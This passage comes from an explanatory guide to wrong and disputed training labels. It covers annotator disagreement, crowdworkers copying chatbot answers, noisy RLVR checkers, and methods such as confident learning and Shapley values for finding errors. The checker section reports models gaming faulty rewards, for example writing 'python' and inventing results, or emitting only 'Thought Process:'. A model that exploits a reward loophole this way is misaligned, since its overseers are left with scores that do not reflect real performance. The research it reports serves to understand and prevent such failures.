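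9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Dawid and Skene's method got 70.7% of the labels right, slightly worse than majority vote (72.0%), but it beat voting by a similar margin on another dataset.

These models are now at least a year old. People seem to make more varied mistakes than the models do, since Kohli estimates that ten human labels were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, depending on the dataset. But this comparison is biased in people's favor because the answer key came from the same population, so any mistake that most people make counts as correct.

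*JABER* (2026), a method for checking labels, therefore allows for two explanations of agreement, correct labels and shared bias, and updates both as new judgements come in. More simply, the office could ask the housing adviser with the full file to check some letters on which every caseworker agreed, as well as disputed ones.

### Why people disagree

The remedy for disagreement depends on its cause. Carelessness is the easiest to fix. A caseworker who ticked the wrong box will usually correct it on a second look, and feedback or retraining can help someone who does it often. Taking the majority label also works well, because careless mistakes are mostly random. If three caseworkers each mislabel 10% of letters independently, the majority label is wrong on only 2.8%.

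Voting is a poor way to resolve disagreements caused by unclear instructions. Suppose the guidance doesn't say whether a tenant who faces eviction on Friday but already has a solicitor counts as urgent. Careful caseworkers will disagree, and a vote will make the more popular reading the policy without anyone having chosen it. Somebody in charge should review the disputed letters, write the missing rule and have the caseworkers label them again. A few letters will lack the information needed to apply any rule, such as one that mentions bailiffs but gives no date. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) calls this problem "impossibility", and the remedy is to add information from the file or leave the letter out.

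Other questions have more than one defensible answer. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) suggests recognising them by whether annotators have to draw on their own beliefs and experiences to answer. Annotators often disagree on such questions when they choose between two AI answers. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) reports that annotators disagreed on over 30% of the examples in two datasets of these choices, and that pure error explained fewer than a quarter of those cases. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined disputed examples and found vague requests that the AI had interpreted reasonably in both answers, differences of taste and format, and disputes over whether the AI should have refused.

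More labels don't necessarily make such disagreement go away. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites earlier research in which people kept disagreeing about whether one sentence followed from another, however many ratings the researchers collected.

### Keeping the spread of answers

For these questions, the office can train the model on the spread of answers. Suppose ten caseworkers read a letter from a parent with a baby and a broken boiler, and six mark it urgent. A majority vote labels the letter "urgent", and training pushes the model towards a probability of 1. If the office records 0.6 instead, the model is pushed towards 0.6. Entering the letter ten times, with six "urgent" labels and four "not urgent", has the same effect.

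*The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) argues that majority votes make sense when people largely agree, such as on whether a picture contains a bird, but that elsewhere the variation is information worth keeping. According to *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025), reducing people's answers to a single label forces a model to express false confidence about ambiguous cases. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) describes a large comparison in which two simple ways of keeping the variation, recording the proportion of people who chose each label and entering each person's label separately, beat more elaborate ones.

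A majority vote discards the minority's view, and the minority may be the caseworkers who know most about housing. Keeping the spread preserves careless mistakes along with real differences of opinion, so the office should deal with carelessness and unclear rules first. Keeping the spread also requires several readers per letter, and with five, the same amount of work covers a fifth as many letters. Even five readers give a poor estimate of how caseworkers are split. If three of the five say "urgent", the share among all caseworkers could be anywhere from 15% to 95%.

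*Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* points out that a model can match the spread of human answers without making good decisions. Even if a model correctly predicts that 60% of caseworkers would call a letter urgent, the office still has to decide what percentage is high enough to treat the letter as urgent.

### Preferences that may not exist

People who give different labels may hold different views, but some may hold no view at all. Developers often train chatbots on preference labels through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate or compare answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and training pushes the chatbot towards answers that the second model scores highly. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that some of these ratings record no stable preference. They draw on survey research going back to Converse, who found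 in 1964 that many people's answers to the same political questions changed almost at random from one interview to the next.

Researchers searched PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot answers, for cases where the same person had scored two identical or nearly identical exchanges. They found 683 such pairs, and in 136 of them (20%) the scores were at least 15 points apart. One annotator gave a routine reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100.

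The researchers then sorted the 44 inconsistent cases in which the exchange was exactly the same by probable cause. They judged that the annotator had no real preference in 25 cases and had formed one on the spot in 14, as when someone scored a neutral answer about a celebrity's merits as a role model at 87 and then 54. Four cases looked like confusion about the task, and one seemed to be a genuine but unsettled opinion. Because all 44 cases were selected for inconsistency, the 57% with no real preference is a poor guide to how many preference labels overall reflect no real preference. The sorting also depends on the researchers' own view of which exchanges could support a preference.

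Ghafouri and colleagues used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI were, to test how wording affects ratings. On three pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points out of 100. One person gave 100 and 0 to two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. However, three pairs are not many, and one is debatable because both of its questions are about taking apart an app, but only one rules out exploiting it.

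Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of the prompts, because the more consistent half of the annotators rated harm 13.2 points higher on average. The researchers conclude that the inconsistency is biased towards leniency and won't average out. But consistent annotators aren't necessarily better judges, since a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 will also look consistent. The researchers also don't yet know whether removing inconsistent annotators produces a better model.

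Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention alone doesn't explain the inconsistencies, because they persist among annotators who pass attention checks. They accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. They also acknowledge that repeat tests can't catch an annotator who consistently judges the wrong thing, for example by reading "helpful" as "emotionally supportive".

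The evidence justifies a small check, but not discarding all the labels. Experts can be inconsistent too, as Goldberg's clinicians were. The office could mix 50 letters that a caseworker labelled months ago into that caseworker's new batch and see how many labels change. It could also offer a "can't tell" option, so that nobody has to invent an opinion.

### Annotators who ask a chatbot

All these checks assume that a person did the judging. Many organisations buy labels through online marketplaces such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific, where people do small tasks for pay and can easily paste them into a chatbot. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West estimated in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that 33–46% of Mechanical Turk workers had used a language model to summarise scientific abstracts, a task that is slow for people and easy for models.

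The choice of marketplace matters a great deal. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and Mechanical Turk in summer 2025 and looked for signs of AI use, such as copying the questions and pasting in long answers. They suspected 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk of using AI. Each group had only about 50 people and the researchers couldn't confirm who had used AI, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be chance. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk didn't solve the problem, because 29.4% of the responses in that version were useless, such as "yes" to open questions.

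The newest figures are lower and come from direct observation. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with 712,930 submissions those workers made between December 2022 and February 2026. ChatGPT had helped with only 1% of the submissions, although 68% of the workers had used it at least once. Twenty-one workers (5%) accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

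The true rate could be higher, because the study covers one well-regarded marketplace and one chatbot, and about three-quarters of the workers also used other AI services more than once a month. However, everyone in the sample used ChatGPT at least weekly, which probably raises the figure. For ordinary work on Prolific, 1% is still the best available estimate, but it would be rash to assume the same rate on Mechanical Turk or for tasks that are tedious for people and easy for a chatbot.

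Buyers can't count on noticing when workers use AI to produce labels. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of researchers in which 44 of the 100 who had crowdsourced free-text answers had seen answers written by AI. The most experienced researchers reported this more often. Multiple-choice labels are also at risk. Sehgal and colleagues found that about half of the AI-assisted submissions in their study involved choices, ratings or exact answers, which Prolific's detector for AI-written text doesn't check. Researchers approved payment for 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions, including all 60 that had a payment decision and came from tasks whose instructions clearly banned AI.

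Copied labels are especially harmful when the buyer wants to compare people with a language model. Suppose people and the model agree on 80% of cases. If 1% of the "human" labels come from that same model, measured agreement is 80.2%. If 84% of them do, it rises to nearly 97%, because most of the comparison is between the model and its own labels.

The office's own caseworkers could also copy labels from the AI assistants on their computers. Decisions made before chatbots existed don't have this problem. For new labels, the office should tell caseworkers whether they may use AI and ask them to record when they do. It should also check each person's work over time for unusual patterns, since a few heavy users may produce most of the copied labels.

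## Working out how wrong labels will affect the system

Suppose the office checks its labels and finds that one in ten is wrong. It can't tell from that figure alone how good the model will be. A model can learn the right rule even when 40% of the labels are wrong, or a harmful one when fewer than 2% are. The effect depends mostly on which letters have the wrong labels, and the office can work out much of it with simple arithmetic before training.

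### How random flips change what the model sees

Take all the letters that look alike to the model, such as those that mention eviction and a date this week, and let p be the share of them that are truly urgent. The model never sees p. It sees only q, the share that caseworkers labelled urgent. Let a be the chance that a caseworker labels a non-urgent letter "urgent", and b the chance that a caseworker labels an urgent letter "not urgent". If neither chance depends on anything else about the letter, then:

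q = p × (1 − b) + (1 − p) × a = a + (1 − a − b) × p

The first part of the middle expression counts urgent letters with correct labels, and the second counts non-urgent letters with wrong labels. The caseworkers' sensitivity is 1 − b and their specificity is 1 − a, so the factor 1 − a − b is their Youden's J.

If caseworkers make both kinds of mistake 20% of the time, the equation becomes q = 0.2 + 0.6p. A true share of 0.9 becomes 0.74 in the labels, 0.6 becomes 0.56, and 0.2 becomes 0.32. A true share of 0.5 stays at 0.5, so every group of letters stays on the same side of one half. A model that flags letters above one half will therefore make the same decisions as if every label had been right. The same is true for any equal error rate below one half. At an error rate of one half, every group has a labelled share of 0.5 and the labels carry no information, and above one half the model's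 decisions are reversed.

The office needs more labels to make up for these errors. If 70% of a group of letters are truly urgent, the office would need 21 correct labels to show, by a margin of two standard errors, that more than half are urgent. With 20% of labels flipped it would need about 65, and with 40% flipped about 620.

Equal error rates are harmless only if the cut-off is one half. The office may well want a lower one, because missing an urgent letter is worse than reading an ordinary one early. With a cut-off of 0.2 and 20% of labels flipped, the model would flag almost everything, since even a letter with almost no chance of being urgent would score about 0.2. To flag letters with a true chance above 0.2, the office would have to set the cut-off at 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.32.

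### When most errors run one way

Overworked caseworkers are probably more likely to miss an urgent letter than to mark a non-urgent one as urgent. Suppose they recorded 40% of urgent letters as not urgent and made no mistakes in the other direction. Then a = 0, b = 0.4 and q = 0.6p. With a cut-off of one half, the model flags a letter only if p is above 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. It would estimate 48% for a letter with an 80% chance of being urgent, and so wouldn't flag it. Collecting more letters labelled the same way wouldn't help, because the estimate would only get closer to 48%.

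Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, quote a formula from a 1992 paper by Lugosi for the damage that unequal error rates can do. When both rates are below one half, the error of the best possible rule grows by a factor of:

1 + 2 × |a − b| / (1 − 2 × the larger of a and b)

Here that is 1 + 0.8/0.2 = 5. This worst case would occur only if every letter had a true chance just below 0.83. The best rule would then flag them all and be wrong on about 17% of them, while the office's model would flag none and be wrong on about 83%.

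If the office knows the error rates, it can correct this problem. A letter with a higher p still has a higher q, so the model ranks the letters correctly, and lowering the cut-off to 0.3 restores the intended rule. Dawid and Skene's method can estimate the rates, provided the caseworkers don't tend to miss the same letters.

### More than two possible answers

A model can tolerate more random errors when there are more possible answers. Suppose the office also sorts its letters among ten departments, and a wrong label is equally likely to name any of the other nine. Even if 80% of the labels are wrong, the right department gets 20% of the labels and each wrong department gets only about 9%. A model that picks the most common label for each kind of letter will therefore choose correctly.

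Let K be the number of possible answers and e the share of labels that are wrong. The right answer remains the most common label if 1 − e is greater than e/(K − 1), or equivalently, if e is below (K − 1)/K. The limit is 50% for two answers, 90% for ten and 99% for a hundred. Priebe and colleagues proved that neural networks can reach the best possible accuracy at any error rate below this limit. The proof assumes unlimited data and a network whose estimates approach the true proportions of the labels.

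Wrong labels must also be evenly spread across the other departments for the limit to apply. If clerks who mislabel a housing letter always send it to the council tax team, the wrong labels on housing letters are all the same, and the limit falls to 50% however many departments there are.

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues tested how close real networks could get to the limit in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017). They started with correctly labelled images and added more and more images with random labels. On MNIST, the benchmark of handwritten digits, a network still got over 90% of the test images right when trained with 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one. A random label is right one time in ten, so about 89% of all the labels were wrong, just under the 90% limit.

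Networks tolerated fewer wrong labels when the images were harder. With ten random labels for each correct one, a network reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. On ImageNet, which has far more categories, a network trained with five random labels for each correct one had the right answer among its five best guesses 70% of the time. In further MNIST tests, the researchers made some wrong digits more common than others. The network did about as well as before unless the most common wrong label was nearly as frequent as the right one.

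The office can't expect the same tolerance. Rolnick and colleagues added wrong labels without removing any correct ones, and they needed more correct labels as the noise grew. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, they needed 2,000 correct labels when each came with 10 random ones (22,000 images in all), and 10,000 when each came with 50 (510,000 images). The office has 20,000 letters, and every wrong label among them replaces a correct one. The wrong labels in these experiments also never depended on what an individual image looked like, so a messy 7 was no more likely to have a wrong label than a neat one.

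Newer tests on text show that a model can fall short of the theory when data are limited. For *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), researchers flipped some of the labels on positive and negative reviews, then trained three language models to tell the two apart.

| Share of labels flipped | GPT-2 | Qwen2 (0.5 billion weights) | Llama-2 (7 billion weights) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3% | 94.4% | 94.1% |
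| 20% | 90.7% | 90.7% | 91.6% |
| 30% | 88.8% | 81.6% | 95.1% |
| 40% | 75.5% | 57.7% | 85.1% |

Flipping 20% of the labels lowered scores by less than four points in every case, while flipping 40% lowered them by between 9 and 37. In theory, the best rule stays the same even with 40% flipped, but one model fell almost to the level of guessing. The results are uneven (Llama-2 did best with 30% of labels flipped), and all three models are old and small by current standards. Spelling and grammar mistakes in the reviews themselves made almost no difference, which is good news for an office that reads letters from the public.

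### Errors that depend on the letter

So far a and b have been the same for every letter, but they differ between long and short letters when caseworkers read only the first page of long ones. Suppose 10% of all letters are urgent, a fifth of the urgent ones are long, and caseworkers miss 70% of the long urgent ones and make no other mistakes. Only 1.4% of all the labels are wrong. But for long letters q = 0.3p, so even one that is certain to be urgent has only a 30% chance of being labelled urgent. If the model can tell long letters from short ones, it will never flag a long letter at a cut-off of one half.

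If the same number of misses had been spread at random over all the urgent letters, b would have been 0.14 for every letter. The model would then have flagged letters with a true chance of being urgent above 0.58 instead of 0.5, and the office might never have noticed the difference.

The office can't fix this with a new cut-off either, because the letters are now in the wrong order. A long letter that is certainly urgent ranks below a short one with a 40% chance of being urgent. The office would need separate error rates for long and short letters, so somebody would first have to suspect that length mattered. DWP's message model may have a similar problem. Key words decided which messages staff checked, so b may be close to 1 for urgent messages without those words.

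### How a model can beat the people it learned from

The same reasoning explains how a model can outperform the people it learned from. In a given chess position, 40% of players might find the best move while 10% choose each of six worse ones. A model that has learned these proportions and always plays the most common move will get the position right every time, compared with 40% of the time for a typical player. But if half the players make the same tempting but wrong capture, the model will make it every time and do worse than the average player.

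Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested this idea in *Transcendence* (2024). They trained each model to predict the next move in online games by players rated up to a certain level. One model learned only from players rated up to 1,000, but played at about 1,500 when it nearly always chose its most probable move. A model that learned from players rated up to 1,300 also reached about 1,500. A third, which learned from players rated up to 1,500, did not exceed that level. The researchers attribute this to less variety in its training games, which left fewer differences for the model to average out.

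The office's model could be more accurate than a typical caseworker, just as the average of Goldberg's psychologists was more accurate than a typical psychologist, but only where the caseworkers make different mistakes, which can cancel out. Mistakes they all make, such as those caused by reading only the first page, would not cancel out.

### When an automatic checker gives the rewards

A model can also learn from an automatic checker instead of labelled examples. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a language model writes several answers to a question and a checker scores each one 1 or 0. Training then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. The checker might compare a final number with an answer key, run a program against a set of tests, or use an LLM judge. Developers use the method mainly for mathematics and programming, but a supplier could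 use it for letters by rewarding verdicts that match the caseworkers' labels.

Checkers also make mistakes. They accept some wrong answers (false positives) and reject some right ones (false negatives). *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, describes the effect of random mistakes with the same equation as for the letters. The average reward is the false-positive rate plus J times the reward the answer deserved, so right answers earn J more than wrong ones on average.

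In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) showed mathematically that the sign of J determines the direction of training when mistakes are random. If J is positive, the model improves, though more slowly than with a perfect checker. If J is zero, it drifts, and if J is negative, it gets worse. They tested this by training a small language model to write Python programs while flipping the checker's verdicts at various rates. Before training, the model solved about 13% of the test problems on the first attempt.

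| Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | J | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 0% | 1 | 20.8% |

The results follow the predicted order. With J at 0.3, accepting wrong answers did more harm than rejecting right ones. The theory also predicts that every model with a positive J will eventually catch up with the one that had a perfect checker, but the researchers stopped training after 1,410 steps, too early to show whether that happens.

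### An answer key that was less wrong than it seemed

Some researchers have even suggested that the answer key hardly matters. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues reported that a model trained on a key containing only wrong answers scored within 5% of one trained on correct answers on the 500 mathematics problems in MATH-500.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked 20 randomly chosen "wrong" answers from that key and found that eight were right. The key consisted of a model's answers that had failed to match the official solutions, but some problems have several valid answers, and the matching software sometimes failed to recognise a correct answer in a different notation.

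To clean the key, the researchers asked a language model, GPT-5 Pro, to list every valid answer to each problem. Software and a second language model then removed any supposedly wrong answer that matched the list, and the researchers checked samples by hand. They found no mistakes in the last sample of 100. The process removed 16.4% of the data and left 12,769 problems with answers that really were wrong.

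The model trained on the cleaned key scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than the same model trained on correct answers, and 10.0 and 8.5 points lower on problems from two American competitions. It did no better than a model rewarded simply for putting any answer in a box. When the researchers mixed right and wrong answers, the loss grew from 1.5 points with 10% wrong to 9.8 points with all wrong. They also tried five newer training methods, some designed for unreliable data. With half the answers wrong, all five fell 3.1 to 7.3 points short of ordinary training on correct answers.

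Deliberately wrong answers are artificial, so Zhu and Kang also measured the effect of real human mistakes. They took 600 examples from BIRD, a public dataset that pairs questions in plain English with the database queries that answer them. One researcher looked for and corrected errors, and another checked the corrections. They corrected 372 of the 600 examples, or 62%. The researchers then trained five models on the original examples and, separately, on the corrected ones, and compared the results on a test that other people had already corrected. The models trained on the original examples scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower.

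The BIRD experiment is the closest of these to the office's situation, because people made the mistakes while doing their ordinary work. The office's labels are unlikely to be 62% wrong, so its loss would probably be smaller.

### Why other studies find that noise does little harm

Several studies have reached more optimistic conclusions. Gupta and Joshi describe a 2026 paper by Plesner and colleagues, *An Imperfect Verifier Is Good Enough*, in which the best score stayed within two points of clean training when up to 15% of verdicts were flipped. In 2025, Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, and a model still rose from 5% to 72% on MATH-500, compared with 76% when no rewards were flipped.

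Gupta and Joshi argue that the studies disagree mostly because they used different kinds of mistakes. The more optimistic studies flipped verdicts at random, so right answers still earned more than wrong ones on average. In Zhu and Kang's mathematics data, the wrong answer in the key was one that a model of the same type had given. On such a question, the checker rejects the right answer every time and rewards a mistake that the model already tends to make. The model earned 149% more reward with the wrong key than with the correct one, because it mostly had to repeat its existing mistakes.

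False positives can do far more damage when a model can learn to cause them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to add and subtract decimal numbers. They knew the correct answers, so they could control which mistakes the checker made. The table shows one model's accuracy after training. Before training, it got 20.6% of the problems right.

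| What the checker did | Correct answers after training |
|---|---|
| Made no mistakes | 85.6% |
| Rejected half of the right answers at random | 84.1% |
| Accepted half of the wrong answers at random | 82.2% |
| Rejected right answers in a common mathematical format | 85.2% |
| Accepted answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% |
| Accepted any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% |
| Accepted any answer containing "python" | 0.6% |

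The two words had different effects because of what the model tended to write with them. After opening an answer with "Certainly!", it usually did the sum correctly. When it used the word "python", it wrote something that looked like a computer program and then invented a result, since it could not run the program. Training rewarded this whole pattern, so the model stopped doing arithmetic.

Measuring Youden's J before training would not have revealed the problem. A checker that accepts half of all wrong answers at random has a J of only 0.5, but the model trained with it did almost as well as one trained with a perfect checker. A checker that accepts any answer containing the word "python" can start with a J close to 1, because few wrong answers contain the word at first. As the model learns to use the word, the checker accepts more wrong answers and J falls. Egashira and colleagues conclude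 that error rates measured before training can't show whether a checker is good enough.

A model has to find such a loophole before it can use it. One model that had already learned to follow instructions never wrote "python" during training, and it learned arithmetic normally. When the checker accepted the word only half the time, the models didn't exploit the loophole. Replacing the faulty checker with a perfect one at every second training step also prevented the collapse, but doing so at every tenth step did not.

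Rejecting right answers did much less harm, because a model can often learn to avoid whatever the checker rejects. In one test the checker rejected every answer in English, and one of the models learned to do its maths in Chinese.

Nobody is likely to build a checker that rewards the word "python", but similar things happen with checkers in real use. Gupta and Joshi describe a model whose LLM judge gave too much credit to phrases that introduce reasoning. By the end of training, 94% of the model's outputs were the words "Thought Process:". With another judge, five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty answers. Some loopholes do little harm, though. In one study, faulty tests for computer programs raised the rewards during training but left the model's accuracy on new problems unchanged.

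### What the type of error leaves unexplained

The same type of error can affect some models and tasks more than others. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) also used a model's own mistakes as labels, replacing the correct answer with the model's most common wrong answer. Models from the Qwen family still kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% of the labels wrong. Models from the Llama family got worse results once half the labels were wrong, and so did a Qwen model on puzzles about graphs (networks of connected points).

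Part of the conflict with Zhu and Kang may come from what the model's results are compared with. A model can improve a good deal on its starting point and still perform much worse than it would have with correct labels. But the contrast between Qwen and Llama suggests that what a model has learned beforehand also matters. Rahman and colleagues found that Llama scored almost equally well on its mathematics training questions whether the labels were right or wrong, which suggests that it was memorising answers. After they gave a small Llama model a lot of extra mathematical text and 43,500 worked solutions, it improved on new problems even with 70% of the labels wrong.

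Heavy noise may therefore do little harm to a model that is already competent in the subject, but the evidence comes from a narrow range of models and tasks. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical. The training data for some Qwen models probably included the MATH-500 problems. When given the first 60% of each problem, one of them could fill in the rest of the text from memory more than half the time. Nobody knows whether heavy noise would do as little harm when the task involves letters about evictions and missed payments.

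If the supplier trains its model with a checker, the office should ask for the checker's false-positive and false-negative rates on the model's own answers at the start and end of training. Gupta and Joshi recommend that researchers report the same figures. The office should also have a caseworker read some of the answers that earned the highest rewards late in training, because a person would notice at once if they all began with "Thought Process:".

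## Finding and correcting wrong labels in a dataset

The office should find out how many labels are wrong and on which letters before it changes anything. The easiest way to start is to check a random sample by hand.

### Checking a random sample

An experienced caseworker draws letters at random from the 20,000 and labels them again, using the full file but without seeing the original labels. The share of original labels in this sample that turn out to be wrong is an estimate of the error rate in the whole set.

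A small sample leaves a lot of doubt about the error rate. If the caseworker checks 100 letters and finds no wrong labels, the true error rate could still be about 3%, because at that rate about 5% of such samples would contain no errors (0.97^100 = 0.048). When a sample contains no errors, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size, or about 1% for 300 letters. If 3 of the 100 labels are wrong, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.6% to 8.5%.

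Suppose the office would accept an error rate of 2% but not one of 5%. To tell the two apart, it needs to check about 420 letters. It would expect about 8 errors if the rate is 2% and 21 if it is 5%. If it treats 14 or more errors as a sign of the higher rate, it will be wrong less than 5% of the time, whichever rate is the true one.

A dataset with a low error rate can still have a serious problem. For example, reading only the first page of each letter might make just 1.4% of all labels wrong. A sample of 420 would then contain about six wrong labels, well under the limit, but all six would be on long letters. The caseworker should therefore look for what the wrong labels have in common.

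The whole dataset would contain about 280 of these missed urgent letters among some 18,000 labelled "not urgent". A caseworker checking at random would have to read about 65 letters to find each one, so the office needs a way to put the likely errors first.

### Ranking the suspects

The best-known method is confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, assembled from several older ideas. For the office's letters it would work like this:

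1. Divide the letters into four parts. Train a model on three of them and use it to predict the labels of the fourth. Repeat until every letter has a prediction from a model that never saw its label, since a model that had seen a wrong label might simply have stored it.
2. Set a threshold for each label. The threshold for "urgent" is the average probability of "urgent" among letters that caseworkers labelled urgent, and likewise for "not urgent".
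3. Give each letter a likely true label, which is the one whose probability reaches its threshold. If both do, take the more probable one. If neither does, leave the letter out of the count.
4. Count the letters in a table of given labels against likely true labels.
5. Take the letters whose two labels differ, and rank them by the probability of the given label minus the probability of the other one, lowest first.

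Here are six letters with made-up predictions.

| Letter | Given label | Probability of urgent | Probability of not urgent | Likely true label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Urgent | 0.65 | 0.35 | Urgent |
| B | Urgent | 0.45 | 0.55 | Urgent |
| C | Urgent | 0.10 | 0.90 | Not urgent |
| D | Not urgent | 0.45 | 0.55 | Urgent |
| E | Not urgent | 0.02 | 0.98 | Not urgent |
| F | Not urgent | 0.28 | 0.72 | Not counted |

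The threshold for "urgent" is (0.65 + 0.45 + 0.10) / 3 = 0.40, and the threshold for "not urgent" is (0.55 + 0.98 + 0.72) / 3 = 0.75. The count is then:

| | Likely urgent | Likely not urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Given label: urgent | 2 | 1 |
| Given label: not urgent | 1 | 1 |

The suspects, in order, are C, with a difference of 0.10 − 0.90 = −0.80, and D, with 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10. A simpler rule, which flags every label that differs from the model's prediction, would have flagged B and missed D. The thresholds take into account that this model seldom gives any letter a high probability of being urgent, so 0.45 is relatively high. With 20,000 letters, the table also gives an estimate of how often caseworkers make each kind of mistake.

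Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang tested the method on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 after deliberately making 20% of the labels wrong. It found 86% of the wrong labels, and 67% of its flags were right. On the training images of ImageNet, which had no planted errors, people checked 500 flagged images and found a problem with 58%. Some of these problems came from the categories themselves. ImageNet has two categories called "maillot", and the table of counts showed hundreds of missiles labelled "projectile". In the office, a large count in one cell of the table might likewise mean that the guidance needs a clearer rule.

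Confident learning assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true answer. First-page reading breaks this assumption. The model gives long urgent letters only about a 0.3 probability of being urgent, which is probably below the threshold for that label, so the method would not flag the mislabelled ones.

### What a search of ten famous test sets found

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) made the method widely known. The researchers applied it to ten popular datasets of images, text and sound. Five Mechanical Turk workers reviewed each flagged example sent for checking, and they confirmed 51% of these flags on average. The researchers estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average, from 0.15% in MNIST to about 10% in a collection of quick drawings.

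These figures are minimums because the workers saw only flagged examples. The estimate for ImageNet based on flagged images was 6%. Experts then examined a random sample of unflagged ImageNet images and found a problem with 16% of them, often that the picture showed more than one thing. This raised the estimate to nearly 20%. Flagged images were 2.6 times as likely as unflagged ones to have a problem, but most of the problems were in unflagged images.

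Correcting the labels hardly changed the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet models, but it nearly reversed their ranking on the mislabelled images alone. On those images, NASNet, a large network, fell from first to 29th, and the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. The researchers suggest that large models had learned the labellers' systematic errors. But the researchers had used another ResNet to choose the suspect images and propose new labels, which probably favoured models of the same family. The reversal is therefore weaker evidence against large models than it looks, although it does show that a model can gain accuracy on a test by reproducing errors in its labels.

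### Scoring examples by their effect on the model

Other methods estimate what each training example does to the finished model. An influence function answers the question of how much the model's error on one case would change if a particular training example counted slightly more. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted it from statistics:

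influence of training letter i on letter t = −gₜ · H⁻¹ · gᵢ

- gᵢ is the list of slopes that describe how the error on letter i changes with each of the model's weights, and gₜ is the same for letter t.
- H is a table describing how sharply the average error over all the training letters curves as the weights move. It measures how strongly the rest of the data resist a change.

Dividing the influence by the number of training letters and reversing its sign gives the approximate effect of deleting letter i, without any retraining.

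The exact calculation takes roughly np² + p³ steps for n letters and p weights. That is easy for a model with 1,000 weights, but with a billion weights, p³ alone is 10²⁷. Koh and Liang found an approximation whose number of steps grows in proportion to n × p. The theory also assumes that training has reached the single best set of weights, which is rarely true of neural networks. In a small network that had not finished learning, the predicted and actual effects still had a correlation of 0.86.

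"Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions" looks for wrong labels by scoring each training example's influence on the model's error on that same example. A high score suggests that the model could fit the label only because that example was in the training data. The paper tests this by flipping 10% of the labels on 4,147 emails marked as spam or not spam, then simulating a reviewer who checks the emails with the highest scores first and always gives the right label. This repaired the data faster than checking emails at random or starting with those the model fitted worst.

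Influence functions consider removing one example while all the others stay. That can be misleading when examples are alike. Suppose letter A and letter B are near copies, and adding either of them raises a model's accuracy from 50% to 60%. Removing just one changes nothing, so each appears worthless. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, instead used the Shapley value, which comes from game theory and shares out the credit for a joint result. Imagine adding the letters in a random order, retraining after each one and recording the change in the test score. A letter's value is its average change over all possible orders. Here the first copy always gains 10 points and the second gains none, so each is worth 5. In symbols:

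value of letter i = (1/n) × the sum, over every set S of other letters, of [V(S with i) − V(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

V is the test score of a model trained on a set, |S| is the number of letters in S, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of sets of that size.

There are 2ⁿ⁻¹ such sets, which is 524,288 for 20 letters and a number with about 6,000 digits for 20,000. Ghorbani and Zou sampled random orders and stopped each one when adding more letters made little difference, but this still requires a lot of retraining. In their tests, deliberately mislabelled examples had some of the lowest values, and checking the lowest values first found them sooner than the one-at-a-time method did.

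A Shapley value depends on the test used to calculate it. If the office's test labels come from the same readers who read only the first page, correctly labelled long letters will seem to lower the score, and the method will rank them as likely to be mislabelled.

### A 2026 audit of preference data

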